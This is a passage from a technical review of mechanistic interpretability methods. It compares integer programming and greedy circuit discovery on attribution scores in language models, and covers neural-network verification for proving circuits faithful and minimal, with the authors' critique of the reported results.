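The formula also describes only the neuron's strongest activations. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) switched off each neuron in a ResNet-50 image classifier and measured how the classifier's accuracy and loss changed. The 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most strongly accounted for only 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% for 31%. One neuron responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones. The best formula for the top 0.5% of positions could leave out the dogs. La Rosa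 and Gilpin repeated their comparison on a wider range of high activations for 50 DenseNet161 neurons, and beam search again gave a different formula for about a third of them.

A stronger test of a description is whether it predicts what the model will do with new inputs. Mu and Andreas used their formulas to choose image patches that changed the model's prediction in the expected way when pasted into a picture. The same test on neurons where beam search and exact search give different formulas would show whether the higher-scoring formula is more useful, but La Rosa and Gilpin compare the formulas only by overlap and by looking at examples.

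## Does integer programming build more faithful circuits from attribution scores?

Exact search works for probes and formulas because a solver can calculate bounds on their scores. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate a circuit's faithfulness, which researchers can measure only by running the model. Nikankin and colleagues therefore used their integer program to maximise a substitute, the total attribution score of the circuit's edges.

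### How the edges get their scores

The direct way to score an edge is to patch it alone and measure how much the model's output changes. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, so this takes 32,491 runs per prompt. Edge attribution patching replaces these runs with a linear estimate. For an edge from component u to component v, it multiplies the change in u's output between the altered prompt and the original by the gradient of the task measure with respect to v's input. One backward pass gives this gradient for every edge.

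The estimate fails where the gradient is flat. An edge can matter a great deal and still score near zero if the output barely responds to small changes around the original prompt. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, addressed this by averaging the gradient over several blends of the two prompts, a technique called integrated gradients. The score of edge e becomes

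aₑ = (z − z′) · (1/m) Σⱼ gⱼ,

where z and z′ are u's outputs on the original and altered prompts, and gⱼ is the gradient at v's input when the model runs on the j-th blend of their token embeddings. They found that m = 5 blends were enough. A positive score means that the edge helps the model prefer the right answer, and a negative score means that it gets in the way.

### Turning scores into a circuit

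The simplest way to build a circuit is to keep the highest-scoring edges. Some of those edges may start at a component that receives nothing from the input, or end at one that has no path to the output. Researchers prune such edges before testing the circuit, because these edges cannot carry information from the prompt to the output.

Hanna and colleagues' greedy algorithm works backwards from the output, adding the best-scoring edges, so every edge has a path to the output but not necessarily one from the input. When they scored edges by plain attribution patching for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2, pruning removed every edge from circuits of 100 and 200 edges. Scoring with integrated gradients reduced the problem, and a circuit of 1,000 edges kept 916.

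Suppose a model has a source (the input), an output, and two components, A and B:

| Edge | Score |
|---|---|
| A to output | 5 |
| B to output | 4 |
| source to B | 3 |
| source to A | 0 |

With a budget of two edges, the greedy builder picks the edge from A to the output, then the edge from B to the output. Neither A nor B is connected to the source, so pruning leaves an empty circuit. The best connected circuit runs from the source through B to the output, with a total score of 7. With a budget of three, the greedy builder would also add the edge from the source to B, and pruning would leave this same circuit. In this example, looking ahead helps only when the budget is very tight.

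### The integer program

Nikankin and colleagues give each edge e a variable xₑ and each component v a variable y_v, which are 1 if the circuit includes them and 0 otherwise. With a budget of k edges, the program is

maximise Σₑ aₑxₑ

subject to:

- Σₑ xₑ ≤ k. The circuit has at most k edges.
- y_source = y_output = 1. The circuit includes the source and the output.
- xₑ ≤ y_u and xₑ ≤ y_v for every edge e from u to v. An edge can be in the circuit only if both its ends are.
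- Σ xₑ over the edges into v ≥ y_v, for every v except the source. Each included component receives at least one selected edge.
- Σ xₑ over the edges out of u ≥ y_u, for every u except the output. Each included component sends at least one selected edge.
- Σ xₑ over the edges with positive scores ≥ qk. This optional quota requires the number of positive edges to be at least a fraction q of the budget.

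Together, the fourth and fifth constraints put every selected edge on a path from source to output. Information in a transformer flows only forwards, so following selected edges back from a component must eventually lead to the source. In the example, selecting the edge from A to output forces y_A = 1, so the other selected edge must be the one from source to A. The total is then 5, so the program chooses B instead.

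Hanna and colleagues had suspected that finding the best connected circuit is NP-hard. Nikankin and colleagues used CBC, an open-source solver, and left the largest model out of their main experiments because of the computation required.

### What the two benchmark measures reward

They tested the program on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark of Mueller and colleagues, which scores a method by the faithfulness f of its circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. CPR is the area under the resulting curve (higher is better), and CMD is the area between the curve and f = 1 (lower is better).

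Only CMD measures faithfulness in the sense of matching the full model. A circuit that omits the edges that reduce support for the right answer can support that answer more strongly than the full model does, which raises CPR above 1. The benchmark therefore ranks edges by signed score when building circuits for CPR and by absolute score when building them for CMD, so that edges with large negative scores can enter the CMD circuits.

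Both measures give small circuits very little weight. Under the benchmark's trapezoidal rule, circuits with 2% of the edges or fewer together account for about 3% of the result, while those with 20% or more account for 85%. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, object to this because nearly every ranking has recovered the behaviour by the time a circuit contains half the candidates. This weighting also disadvantages the integer program. Nikankin and colleagues say their circuits for CMD, which combine the program with the quota, improved most at small sizes, where even a large improvement hardly changes the score.

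### Results on the validation data

The experiments covered six combinations of three models and three tasks. The models were GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). The tasks were indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object described in the prompt, and ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The table compares the integer program with the greedy builder when both use the same scores and nothing else changes.

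| Task and model | CMD, greedy | CMD, program | CPR, greedy | CPR, program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.0411 | 0.0370 | 2.930 | 2.915 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0254 | 0.0242 | 2.255 | 2.193 |
| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.0564 | 0.0646 | 5.441 | 5.349 |
| Colours, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1403 | 0.1348 | 1.242 | 1.384 |
| Colours, Gemma-2 | 0.1234 | 0.1253 | 1.822 | 1.824 |
| Science, Gemma-2 | 0.0417 | 0.0477 | 1.922 | 1.920 |

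The program improved CMD in three of six cases and CPR in two. On average, it did very slightly worse than the greedy builder on both measures. All three cases where CMD got worse involve Gemma-2, the largest model.

Nikankin and colleagues also tried two other changes, one of which was to drop edges with unreliable scores. They drew ten resamples of the training data, a procedure called bootstrapping, and scored every edge on each. In GPT-2 on IOI, 9.1% of the edges with non-negligible scores were positive in some resamples and negative in others. They kept an edge only if a 95% confidence interval around its mean score lay entirely on one side of a threshold. They calculated the interval's half-width as 1.96σ/√10, where σ is the standard deviation across resamples. But in bootstrapping, σ already estimates the uncertainty in the score, so dividing it by √10 makes the interval about a third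 as wide as it should be and the filter more lenient than the 95% level suggests.

The other change was the quota for positive edges, which they introduced because ranking by absolute score can admit too many negative edges. They also tried the quota with the greedy builder.

The next table counts the cases in which the program did better than the greedy builder. In each row, both use the same additional changes.

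| Other changes in use | Better CMD | Better CPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Bootstrapping | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Quota | 4 of 6 | not tested |
| Bootstrapping and quota | 2 of 6 | not tested |

That makes 14 wins out of 24 on CMD and 5 out of 12 on CPR, which is about what we would expect if the program made no difference. The other changes had clearer effects. Bootstrapping alone improved CPR in all six cases, though it raised CMD from 0.025 to 0.285 for Qwen-2.5 on IOI. With the greedy builder, the quota cut CMD for GPT-2 on IOI from 0.041 to 0.022. Replacing the greedy builder with the program while keeping the quota raised it to 0.037.

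The results for different quotas are also puzzling. With the integer program, quotas of 60% to 90% gave exactly the same CMD as no quota, while quotas of 30% to 55% gave different values in five of the six cases. The quota is a minimum, so a circuit that is best with no quota and meets a 90% quota also meets a 30% quota, and should still be the best. Possible explanations are ties between circuits, the solver stopping early, or the code applying the quota differently from the formula.

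### Results on the test data

For the test data, Nikankin and colleagues chose the program with the quota for CMD and the program with bootstrapping for CPR. They did not test the program on its own.

| Task and model | CMD, greedy | CMD, program + quota | CPR, greedy | CPR, program + bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| IOI, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
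| IOI, Gemma-2 | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Colours, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Colours, Gemma-2 | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Science, Gemma-2 | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

The combinations did better than the greedy builder in four of six cases on each measure. The improvements in CMD are tiny, at most 0.0026, and the loss for Gemma-2 on IOI is larger than all of them combined. The one sizeable gain in CPR, for Qwen-2.5 on IOI, probably comes from bootstrapping, which did slightly better without the integer program on the validation data for that case. The colour task has only 50 test questions, so small differences on it mean little.

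The greedy builder may also be a weak baseline. Mueller and colleagues took the top-scoring edges without requiring any connections, using the same kind of scores and the same public test sets. They report a CMD of 0.03 for GPT-2 on IOI and lower than the integer program's in the other five cases, including 0.08 against 0.18 for Qwen-2.5 on the colour task. Other settings may have differed too, but these figures are no evidence that the connection constraints help.

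Nikankin and colleagues also entered a competition based on the benchmark, with a method that combined all three changes. On the private test sets, its CMD was lower than Mueller and colleagues' reported baseline in three cases, the same to two decimal places in four, and higher in two. It was much higher in one of those two, the colour task for the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1, where CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for the baseline and 0.74 for random circuits. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* praises the entry's CMD scores overall, but suggests that they come from removing inconsistent edges and mixing positive edges with high-magnitude ones, without crediting the integer program.

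A rival entry by Mondorf and colleagues kept the usual selection step but averaged the scores of four methods. Its CPR was higher in all three cases that both teams entered (for GPT-2 on IOI, 2.43 against 1.89), and its CMD was lower in one of them.

### Why a higher total did not bring more faithfulness

Much higher total attribution scores made the circuits hardly any more faithful, which Nikankin and colleagues blame on inaccurate scores. They don't publish the totals. They suggest that better scores could bring out the full benefit of integer programming.

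The scores contain errors. Hanna and colleagues compared them with the results of actually patching each edge in GPT-2 and found correlations above 0.8 on all six of their tasks, but small errors on individual edges add up over thousands of edges. Optimisation makes this worse because it is more likely to select edges whose scores are too high, so a solver that searches more thoroughly for a high total may partly be finding overestimates. The bootstrapping results fit this explanation, since the program improved CMD in five of six cases once the least stable edges were removed, although all five gains were under 0.006.

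However, exact scores wouldn't be enough. Mueller and colleagues also built circuits from the measured effect of patching each edge. For GPT-2 on IOI, these circuits had a CMD of 0.02, slightly better than integrated gradients. But for Qwen-2.5 their CMD was 0.49, compared with 0.02 for integrated gradients. Measuring the effects took so long that the researchers used fewer examples, which may explain part of the gap. They also point out that testing edges one at a time may not predict what happens when many edges change together.

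The integer program treats the effects of single edges as additive. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) defines the interaction of two edges as the effect of changing both minus the effects of changing each separately. The paper shows that for small changes Δ₁ and Δ₂ to the input of the same component, the interaction is approximately Δ₁ᵀQΔ₂, where Q is the matrix of second derivatives of the task measure. If this term is not zero, separate scores for the two edges cannot describe their combined effect.

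Logic gates show how badly a sum can go wrong. Suppose two edges feed a component that contributes 4 points to the right answer.

- If either edge is enough (an OR gate), patching one of them changes nothing, so both score 0. The program has no reason to include either edge, and a circuit without them loses 4 points.
- If the component needs both edges (an AND gate), patching either one costs 4 points, so both score 4. The program counts 8 points for the pair, and 4 for one edge alone, which is useless without the other.

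Exact patching would produce the same scores. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) sorted the edges of language-model circuits by gate type and removed one or two at a time. Removing one edge from an OR gate had little effect, and removing two from an AND gate did about as much damage as removing one.

Attention heads interact strongly in the best-known circuit, which GPT-2 uses for IOI. Heads called name movers copy the right name to the output, and backup heads take over if the name movers fail. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) switched off eleven of these primary and backup heads one at a time, and the drops in the right answer's margin added up to 0.67. Switching off all eleven together lowered the margin by 1.30, about half of its normal value of 2.57. For a random set of the same size, the sum of the individual drops was close to the drop from switching off the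 whole set. Adding up scores may therefore work for most of the model but fail for the parts that a circuit is supposed to identify.

Backup heads can also reverse a ranking. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the backup heads scored 0.74 under ordinary patching, while the primary heads scored only 0.14. When they held other, later heads at their normal values to stop them from compensating, the primary heads scored 1.16 and the backup heads 0.60.

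Another limitation of attribution scores is that each one estimates the effect of patching a single edge while the rest of the model is intact, whereas testing a small circuit involves patching almost everything else.

Even if the scores were perfectly accurate and additive, maximising their total could select a circuit that overshoots the full model. Suppose a model has five edges with true effects of 8, 7, 2, −4 and −3, which total 10. With a budget of two edges, the program selects 8 and 7, whether it maximises signed or absolute scores, and the circuit's total of 15 gives f = 1.5. The most faithful circuit is 8 and 2, which total exactly 10. Maximising the total suits CPR, which rewards exceeding the full model's total, but CMD requires a total close to the full model's. An integer program could target this gap directly by minimising a variable t subject to −t ≤ Σₑ aₑxₑ − T ≤ t, where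 T is the full model's total. Nikankin and colleagues instead use the quota to adjust the balance between positive and negative edges.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) argues that CMD penalizes methods for correctly identifying harmful components, because including them lowers f. This is a fair objection for small circuits, which may include the harmful edges before the helpful ones that balance them. But the integer program also failed to improve CPR consistently, so the objection to CMD isn't enough to defend it.

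### Could a program include interactions?

A program could add a term Iₑₕxₑxₕ for each pair of edges, where Iₑₕ is their interaction. Solvers can handle these products by replacing each with a new 0-or-1 variable. But GPT-2's 32,491 edges form about 528 million pairs, and someone would have to estimate the interaction for each one. Its 144 attention heads form only 10,296 pairs, which seems manageable, although a pairwise program would still miss interactions among three or more heads.

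No study from 2026 appears to have used integer programming to choose circuits, from attribution scores or otherwise. Some recent methods still select greedily from fixed scores. For example, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) scores its candidates once with integrated gradients and removes them in order of score until the model's attention to a given token falls below a threshold. The most similar optimisation method is CircuitLasso, from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026), which infers the connections between neurons by sparse regression. *MechRL* trains a reinforcement learning agent to search for edges.

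The method of Vaidyanathan and colleagues deals with interactions most directly. It gives every attention head an adjustable weight, samples sets of heads according to the weights, patches each set in the model, and raises the weights of heads in sets with large effects. The sets shrink during training, but they start large, which exposes effects that appear only when several heads are patched together. On the benchmark's public test sets, a single untuned run achieved a better CMD than the published circuits of Matryoshka Attribution, another 2026 method. The search doesn't prove that no better set exists, but it computes its objective by running the model with whole sets patched, so it doesn't have to assume that effects add up. Hadad and colleagues also test circuits on the network itself, but they seek proofs.

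## Can a circuit be proved faithful, and proved to be the smallest?

Patching a model's components measures a circuit's faithfulness only on the inputs tested, so the circuit could still fail on a very similar input. A proof of faithfulness has to cover every input in a range. Researchers in neural network verification have developed tools for this, mainly to check whether small changes to an image can change a classifier's answer, and Hadad and colleagues apply those tools to circuits.

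### A network as a set of constraints

Many image networks consist largely of ReLU units. Such a unit computes a weighted sum a of the previous layer's outputs, plus a constant, and outputs h = max(0, a). Suppose we know that a lies between a negative number L and a positive number U. A variable z, which is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is not, then turns the unit into linear constraints:

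- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a
- h ≤ Uz
- h ≤ a − L(1 − z)
- z ∈ {0, 1}

If z = 0, the unit's output h must be zero, and h ≥ a permits this only when a is not positive. If z = 1, h must be at least a and at most a, so h = a. With one group of constraints for each unit, the whole network becomes a mixed-integer program, and a solver can find the largest value a network output takes over every permitted input. The variable z only indicates whether a unit is active on a particular input. It doesn't select neurons for a circuit in the way that the 0/1 variables in best-subset selection select predictors.

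Wider limits L and U loosen the relaxation, much as a larger M does in subset selection. For a unit with a = 0, the true output is 0, but the relaxation allows outputs up to 1.2 when L = −2 and U = 3, and up to 50 when L = −100 and U = 100. Solvers tighten the limits by working forward from the input, calculating the smallest and largest sum each unit can receive. If the inputs vary only a little, many units are always active or always inactive, and these need no 0/1 variable.

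ElAraby, Wolf and Carvalho (2020) used this encoding early on to score neurons, in *Identifying Critical Neurons in ANN Architectures using Mixed Integer Programming*. They gave each neuron a score s between 0 and 1 and subtracted (1 − s)U from its input whenever U was positive, so a low score weakens the neuron. The solver chose all the scores together, weighing low scores against classification errors on ten images, one from each class. In a network with 400 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits, removing the 43% of neurons with the lowest scores reduced accuracy from 97.9% to 96.6%. Removing the same number at random reduced it to 77.1%, and removing high-scoring ones reduced it to 50%. The scores are informative, but they don't certify a subset, because they can be fractional and the researchers tuned the cut-off for each architecture.

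A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs and a condition that the output should never meet. It proves that no input in the region produces an output that meets the condition, finds an input that does, or runs out of time. Hadad and colleagues use α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 contest that Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. α,β-CROWN calculates linear bounds on each layer's outputs. When these bounds are too loose, it uses branch-and-bound, splitting the problem into cases by whether a unit is active. For smaller networks it can also use the mixed-integer encoding.

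### Comparing a circuit with its network

Hadad and colleagues call a circuit input-robust if it stays close to the full model N throughout a region around some chosen inputs:

|f_C(x) − f_N(x)| ≤ δ for every x in the region.

In most of their experiments, f_N(x) is the full model's score for the correct class, and f_C(x) is the circuit's score when every component outside the circuit outputs zero. The region contains every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε.

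Verifiers usually take a single network, so Hadad and colleagues stack the model and a copy of it into one larger network. Both halves receive the same image. In the copy, they fix the components outside the circuit at zero. The verifier then searches for an image on which the two scores for the correct class differ by more than δ. (Ladner and colleagues report that the competition's new file format can express properties of several networks, which may make such comparisons easier to write.)

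A small example shows what verification adds to testing. Suppose a network has one input x and two units, h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5), and outputs h₁ + 30h₂. The proposed circuit keeps only h₁. At x = 0.5 the circuit and the network both output 0.5, so a test at that input finds no error. Let x vary by up to 0.1 from there, with a tolerance of δ = 2. The outputs still agree where h₂ is inactive, but differ by 30(x − 0.5) where it is active, which reaches 3 at x = 0.6. The verifier would return that input as a counterexample. If x can vary by only 0.05, the difference never exceeds 1.5, so the verifier would prove the circuit faithful over that region.

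Hadad and colleagues find circuits by greedy removal, going through the components from the last layer to the first. They compare two versions. The sampled version checks the difference only on the original images. The verified version drops a component only if the verifier proves that the difference stays within δ over the whole region.

They used four small networks. Three classify handwritten digits (MNIST), photographs (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), and the fourth predicts a control value for a taxiing aircraft from a runway image (TaxiNet). The components are neurons in the MNIST network and convolutional filters in the others. For each network they built at least 100 circuits, each from three images, all of the same class in the classification tasks. The figures are averages, and "robust" is the share of circuits that stayed within δ over the region.

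| Network | Components | Kept, sampled | Kept, verified | Robust, sampled | Robust, verified | Seconds, sampled | Seconds, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 100% | 0.3 | 612 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 100% | 0.2 | 2,971 |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 100% | 0.1 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 | 180 |

(The MNIST network has 13 and 11 hidden neurons and ten outputs. Hadad and colleagues give the total as 31 in one place, but the layers add up to 34, and their percentages use 34.)

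The verified circuits are robust by construction, so the interesting results are the low robustness of the sampled circuits and the small increase in size needed to fix it. In MNIST, verification mostly added neurons to much the same circuit. On average, a verified circuit had about four neurons that the sampled one lacked, and was missing fewer than one that the sampled one had.

The sampled method is a weak baseline, however, because it uses only three images. Researchers routinely attack classifiers by using gradients to search a region for the worst input, and the same search could have tested each removal with little computation. It wouldn't have proved the circuit faithful, but it might have caught many of the failures, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement required a proof.

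Greedy removal also tends to leave a circuit close to the limit, since it keeps dropping components while the difference stays below δ. A circuit that differs from the model by 1.99 on the original images may fail because a tiny change raises the difference to 2.01. Hadad and colleagues tried a test closer to what a user of the classifier would care about, which requires the correct class to keep at least half its original lead over the runner-up. Sampled MNIST circuits passed this test over the whole region 73% of the time. The size gap was wider under this test, though, with verified circuits keeping 12.0 neurons on average and sampled ones only 5.2.

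### When the verifier runs out of time

The results depend on how far the pixels may change. These are the MNIST figures for δ = 2:

| ε | Robust, sampled | Kept, verified | Seconds, verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 46.0% | 14.5 | 677 |
| 0.009 | 25.3% | 15.8 | 664 |
| 0.010 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 612 |
| 0.050 | 0% | 28.8 | 1,700 |

In the last row, the verifier almost certainly failed to prove that some irrelevant output neurons were irrelevant. The test uses only the score for the correct class, so nine of the ten output neurons cannot affect it. That leaves at most 25 neurons that can matter, yet the average circuit kept 28.8. The running time fits this explanation, since 1,700 seconds for 34 removals is 50 seconds each, and Hadad and colleagues allowed 45 seconds of branch-and-bound per query. The row is therefore not good evidence that a circuit needs most of the network to withstand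 larger changes.

The verifier can fail in this way even when the two halves of the stacked network agree exactly. If it has only bounded each score between 4 and 9, it cannot rule out a difference of 5. It has to split on many units to prove that the scores rise and fall together. A component may therefore remain in a verified circuit because the circuit needs it or because the verifier ran out of time. The proof of faithfulness holds in both cases, but the circuit has not been proved minimal if the verifier ran out of time.

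Hadad and colleagues also examined a first-layer filter that, for a CIFAR-10 picture of a bird, was in the verified circuit but not in the sampled one. On an altered version of the picture, the filter responded strongly to the area below the bird, where most of the alteration was. They suggest that it stabilises the signal there. If so, the filter helps the circuit imitate the model on altered images, but it may have little to do with how the model recognises birds.

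The proofs also concern a slightly idealised network. Ladner and colleagues point out that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers as they run a network. The competition allows output discrepancies of up to 10⁻⁴ when it judges counterexamples. Discrepancies this small hardly matter for a circuit well within its limit, but greedy removal produces circuits close to the limit.

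### Patching with a range of values

Setting the outside components to zero is arbitrary and may put the network in a state that never occurs naturally. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, patching robustness. The circuit processes a fixed image x while the outside components take the values they would have on another image x′. The circuit passes if, for every x′ in a region, its output stays within δ of the full model's output on x.

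The stacked network needs different wiring for this. One half runs the full model on x′, and the other runs the circuit on x. Wherever the circuit lacks a component, a connection copies in that component's value from the full model. The verifier varies x′ and compares the circuit's output with the full model's known output on x.

This table compares circuits found by zero patching, by mean patching (which uses each component's average over 100 training images) and by verification. The three "robust" columns give the share of each method's circuits that passed the new test.

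| Network | Kept, zero | Kept, mean | Kept, verified | Robust, zero | Robust, mean | Robust, verified | Seconds, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20.0 | 19.2 | 17.0 | 58.0% | 55.7% | 100% | 715 |
| CIFAR-10 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 65.6 | 46.4% | 33.3% | 100% | 5,409 |
| GTSRB | 32.6 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 38.0% | 40.5% | 100% | 2,907 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 57.1% | 63.3% | 100% | 176 |

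The robustness figures leave out circuits whose final check timed out. This happened in 31% of cases for CIFAR-10, so its figures are less certain than the others. The CIFAR-10 circuits were also barely reduced, keeping about 65 of 72 filters under a strict tolerance of 0.1.

The verified MNIST circuits are smaller than those found with zero patching, even though their guarantee is stronger, because the replacement values come from images nearly identical to x. With ε = 0.01, no pixel in x′ differs from x by more than 0.01, so the patched components still carry most of the information about the digit. As ε shrinks to zero, even the empty circuit passes, because every component gets back its original value. The verified circuits grew from 11.3 neurons at ε = 0.005 to 23.2 at ε = 0.05.

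In the usual experiments on language models, the replacement values come from a prompt that lacks the relevant information, so a circuit passes only if it supplies that information itself. A patching-robust circuit only has to make up for small disturbances elsewhere, so the proof, though rigorous, is weaker evidence of which neurons recognise the digit.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four things a researcher might mean by calling a circuit minimal. All four assume a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, which could be a proof over a region or an ordinary measurement with a threshold.

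- A **quasi-minimal** circuit is faithful and contains at least one component whose removal makes it unfaithful.
- A **locally minimal** circuit becomes unfaithful if any single component is removed.
- A **subset-minimal** circuit becomes unfaithful if any group of its components is removed, whatever the size of the group.
- A **cardinally minimal** circuit has the fewest components of all faithful circuits.

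They illustrate the differences with a toy network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. Six components feed an XOR gate, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ each |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ each |
| v₆ | x₂ XOR x₂, which is always 0 |

Two equal inputs to an XOR gate cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂. A circuit is faithful only if it outputs x₂ for all four input combinations.

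The smallest faithful circuit is v₁ alone, so it is cardinally minimal. The pair v₂ and v₄ also works, since x₁ XOR (x₁ XOR x₂) = x₂. Neither is enough alone, so the pair is subset-minimal, although it is twice the size of the smallest circuit. The triple v₁, v₂ and v₃ is locally minimal because removing any one of them breaks it, but it is not subset-minimal because removing both v₂ and v₃ leaves v₁, which works.

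Hadad and colleagues use the circuit v₁ to v₅ to illustrate quasi-minimality, the weakest claim, but they are wrong that it meets no stricter definition. It is also locally minimal, because removing any one of the five leaves an uncancelled term and changes the output. The full set of six is a better example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, since v₆ can be removed without changing the output but v₁ cannot.

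Starting from all six components, greedy removal can drop only v₆, whatever order it uses, so it stops with five components when one would be enough. Hadad and colleagues also construct networks in which pairs of identical units cancel, and show that greedy removal can keep any number of these useless pairs. The result of greedy removal still passes the natural check of switching off each remaining component in turn, so a researcher might well conclude that all of them are necessary.

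### When greedy removal is enough

Different search procedures reach different kinds of minimality:

| Procedure | Faithfulness tests for 34 components | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search | about 6 | quasi-minimal |
| One greedy pass | 34 | passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Repeated greedy passes | up to 595 | locally minimal |

Binary search puts the components in a fixed order and looks for a point where removing everything before it leaves a faithful circuit but removing one more component does not. Repeated passes recheck components that an earlier pass kept, in case later removals have made them unnecessary.

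A single greedy pass gives a much stronger guarantee if the faithfulness test is monotonic, which means that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The final circuit C is then subset-minimal, meaning that no smaller circuit inside it is faithful. Suppose C did contain a smaller faithful circuit C′, and take a component that is in C but not in C′. When the algorithm considered dropping that component, the other remaining components included all of C′, so by monotonicity they formed a faithful circuit. The algorithm would therefore have dropped the component, so it could not be in C.

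The toy network is not monotonic, because v₁ works alone but fails when v₂ is added. Real networks can also be non-monotonic whenever one component cancels another. Zero patching does not prevent this, so the input-robust circuits in the first experiment are not guaranteed to be subset-minimal.

Hadad and colleagues prove that a test requiring both input and patching robustness is monotonic if the patching region includes the input region, which is easy to arrange, and the activations are "closed under concatenation". The second condition means that if one group of components takes certain values on one image in the region, and another group takes certain values on a second image, some single image in the region produces both sets of values.

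To see why this matters, suppose two neurons both have activation x and the network outputs their difference, which is always 0. The empty circuit is faithful because both neurons take their values from the same replacement input and cancel. If we add one neuron to the circuit, it uses the real input while the other uses the replacement, and the output is no longer 0. Closure excludes this case because it would require an input on which the two neurons differ, and no such input exists.

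But closure is too strong a condition for an ordinary layered network. The first layer's values determine the value of every later neuron. Closure requires that a later neuron's value on one image can occur together with the first layer's values on any other, so that neuron must have the same value on every image in the region. The MNIST network's second layer and outputs would therefore have to be constant across the region, which is very unlikely in a trained network. The network's faithfulness test may still be monotonic, but the theorem doesn't prove that it is.

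A researcher could also obtain monotonicity by letting each component outside the circuit vary independently, over a range wide enough to include every value it can take when the components feeding it also vary. Adding a component to the circuit would then only restrict the possible activations. However, these ranges would allow combinations of activations that no image produces, and the circuits would probably have to be larger to stay faithful under them.

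### Finding the smallest circuit with hitting sets

Even with a monotonic test, a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. Hadad and colleagues look for the smallest circuit using blocking sets. Under monotonicity, a blocking set is any group of components whose removal makes the full model unfaithful.

Suppose a model has four components, a, b, c and d, and its blocking sets are {a}, {b, c}, {c, d} and every larger set that contains one of these. Every faithful circuit must include at least one member of each blocking set. For example, a circuit with neither b nor c can contain only a and d. The circuit {a, d} is unfaithful because {b, c} is a blocking set, and by monotonicity no part of an unfaithful circuit can be faithful.

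Conversely, a circuit that includes a member of every blocking set must be faithful, because the components outside an unfaithful circuit form a blocking set, and the circuit contains none of them. A set that includes a member of every blocking set is called a hitting set, so the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest hitting set.

In the example, the circuit must contain a, at least one of b and c, and at least one of c and d. Choosing c satisfies the last two requirements, so the smallest circuit is {a, c}. Greedy removal may miss this circuit. If it tests c first, it drops c because the model works without c. It then has to keep b and d, and finishes with {a, b, d}, which is subset-minimal but has three components.

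Once the blocking sets are known, finding the smallest hitting set is an integer program. With sⱼ = 1 if component j is in the circuit and 0 otherwise, it is

minimise Σⱼ sⱼ subject to Σⱼ∈B sⱼ ≥ 1 for every blocking set B.

The program contains no activations or weights, so it can be easy to solve even when each faithfulness test is slow. Hadad and colleagues use RC2, a solver for a closely related logical problem. The duality also works in reverse. The smallest blocking set is the smallest set that includes a component from every faithful circuit, so the same method can find the fewest components you would have to disable to stop a behaviour.

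### What an incomplete list still proves

A large model has far too many sets of components to test them all, but a partial list of blocking sets still gives a lower bound on the size of a faithful circuit. A faithful circuit must contain at least one component from every blocking set, so it cannot be smaller than the smallest set that contains at least one component from each blocking set on the list.

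Hadad and colleagues build the list by testing single components, then pairs, then triples, skipping any set that contains a known blocking set. In the example with four components, the search would go as follows:

- Testing single components finds only {a}. The smallest hitting set is {a}, so the smallest circuit has at least one component. The circuit {a} fails the faithfulness test, and the search continues.
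- Testing pairs finds {b, c} and {c, d}. The smallest hitting set is now {a, c}, so the smallest circuit has at least two components. This circuit passes the faithfulness test, which proves that it is the smallest.

This closely resembles the cutting-plane method for probes, with each blocking set acting as a cut. When a candidate fails, everything outside it is a new blocking set that could go on the list, preferably trimmed to a smaller one first. Hadad and colleagues instead move on to larger sets without using these failures.

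If the verifier times out before deciding whether the model stays faithful without some set, that set must stay off the list of blocking sets. Leaving out a true blocking set only weakens the lower bound, but including a set that isn't blocking can make the bound too high and produce a false proof of minimality.

### Which circuits were proved smallest

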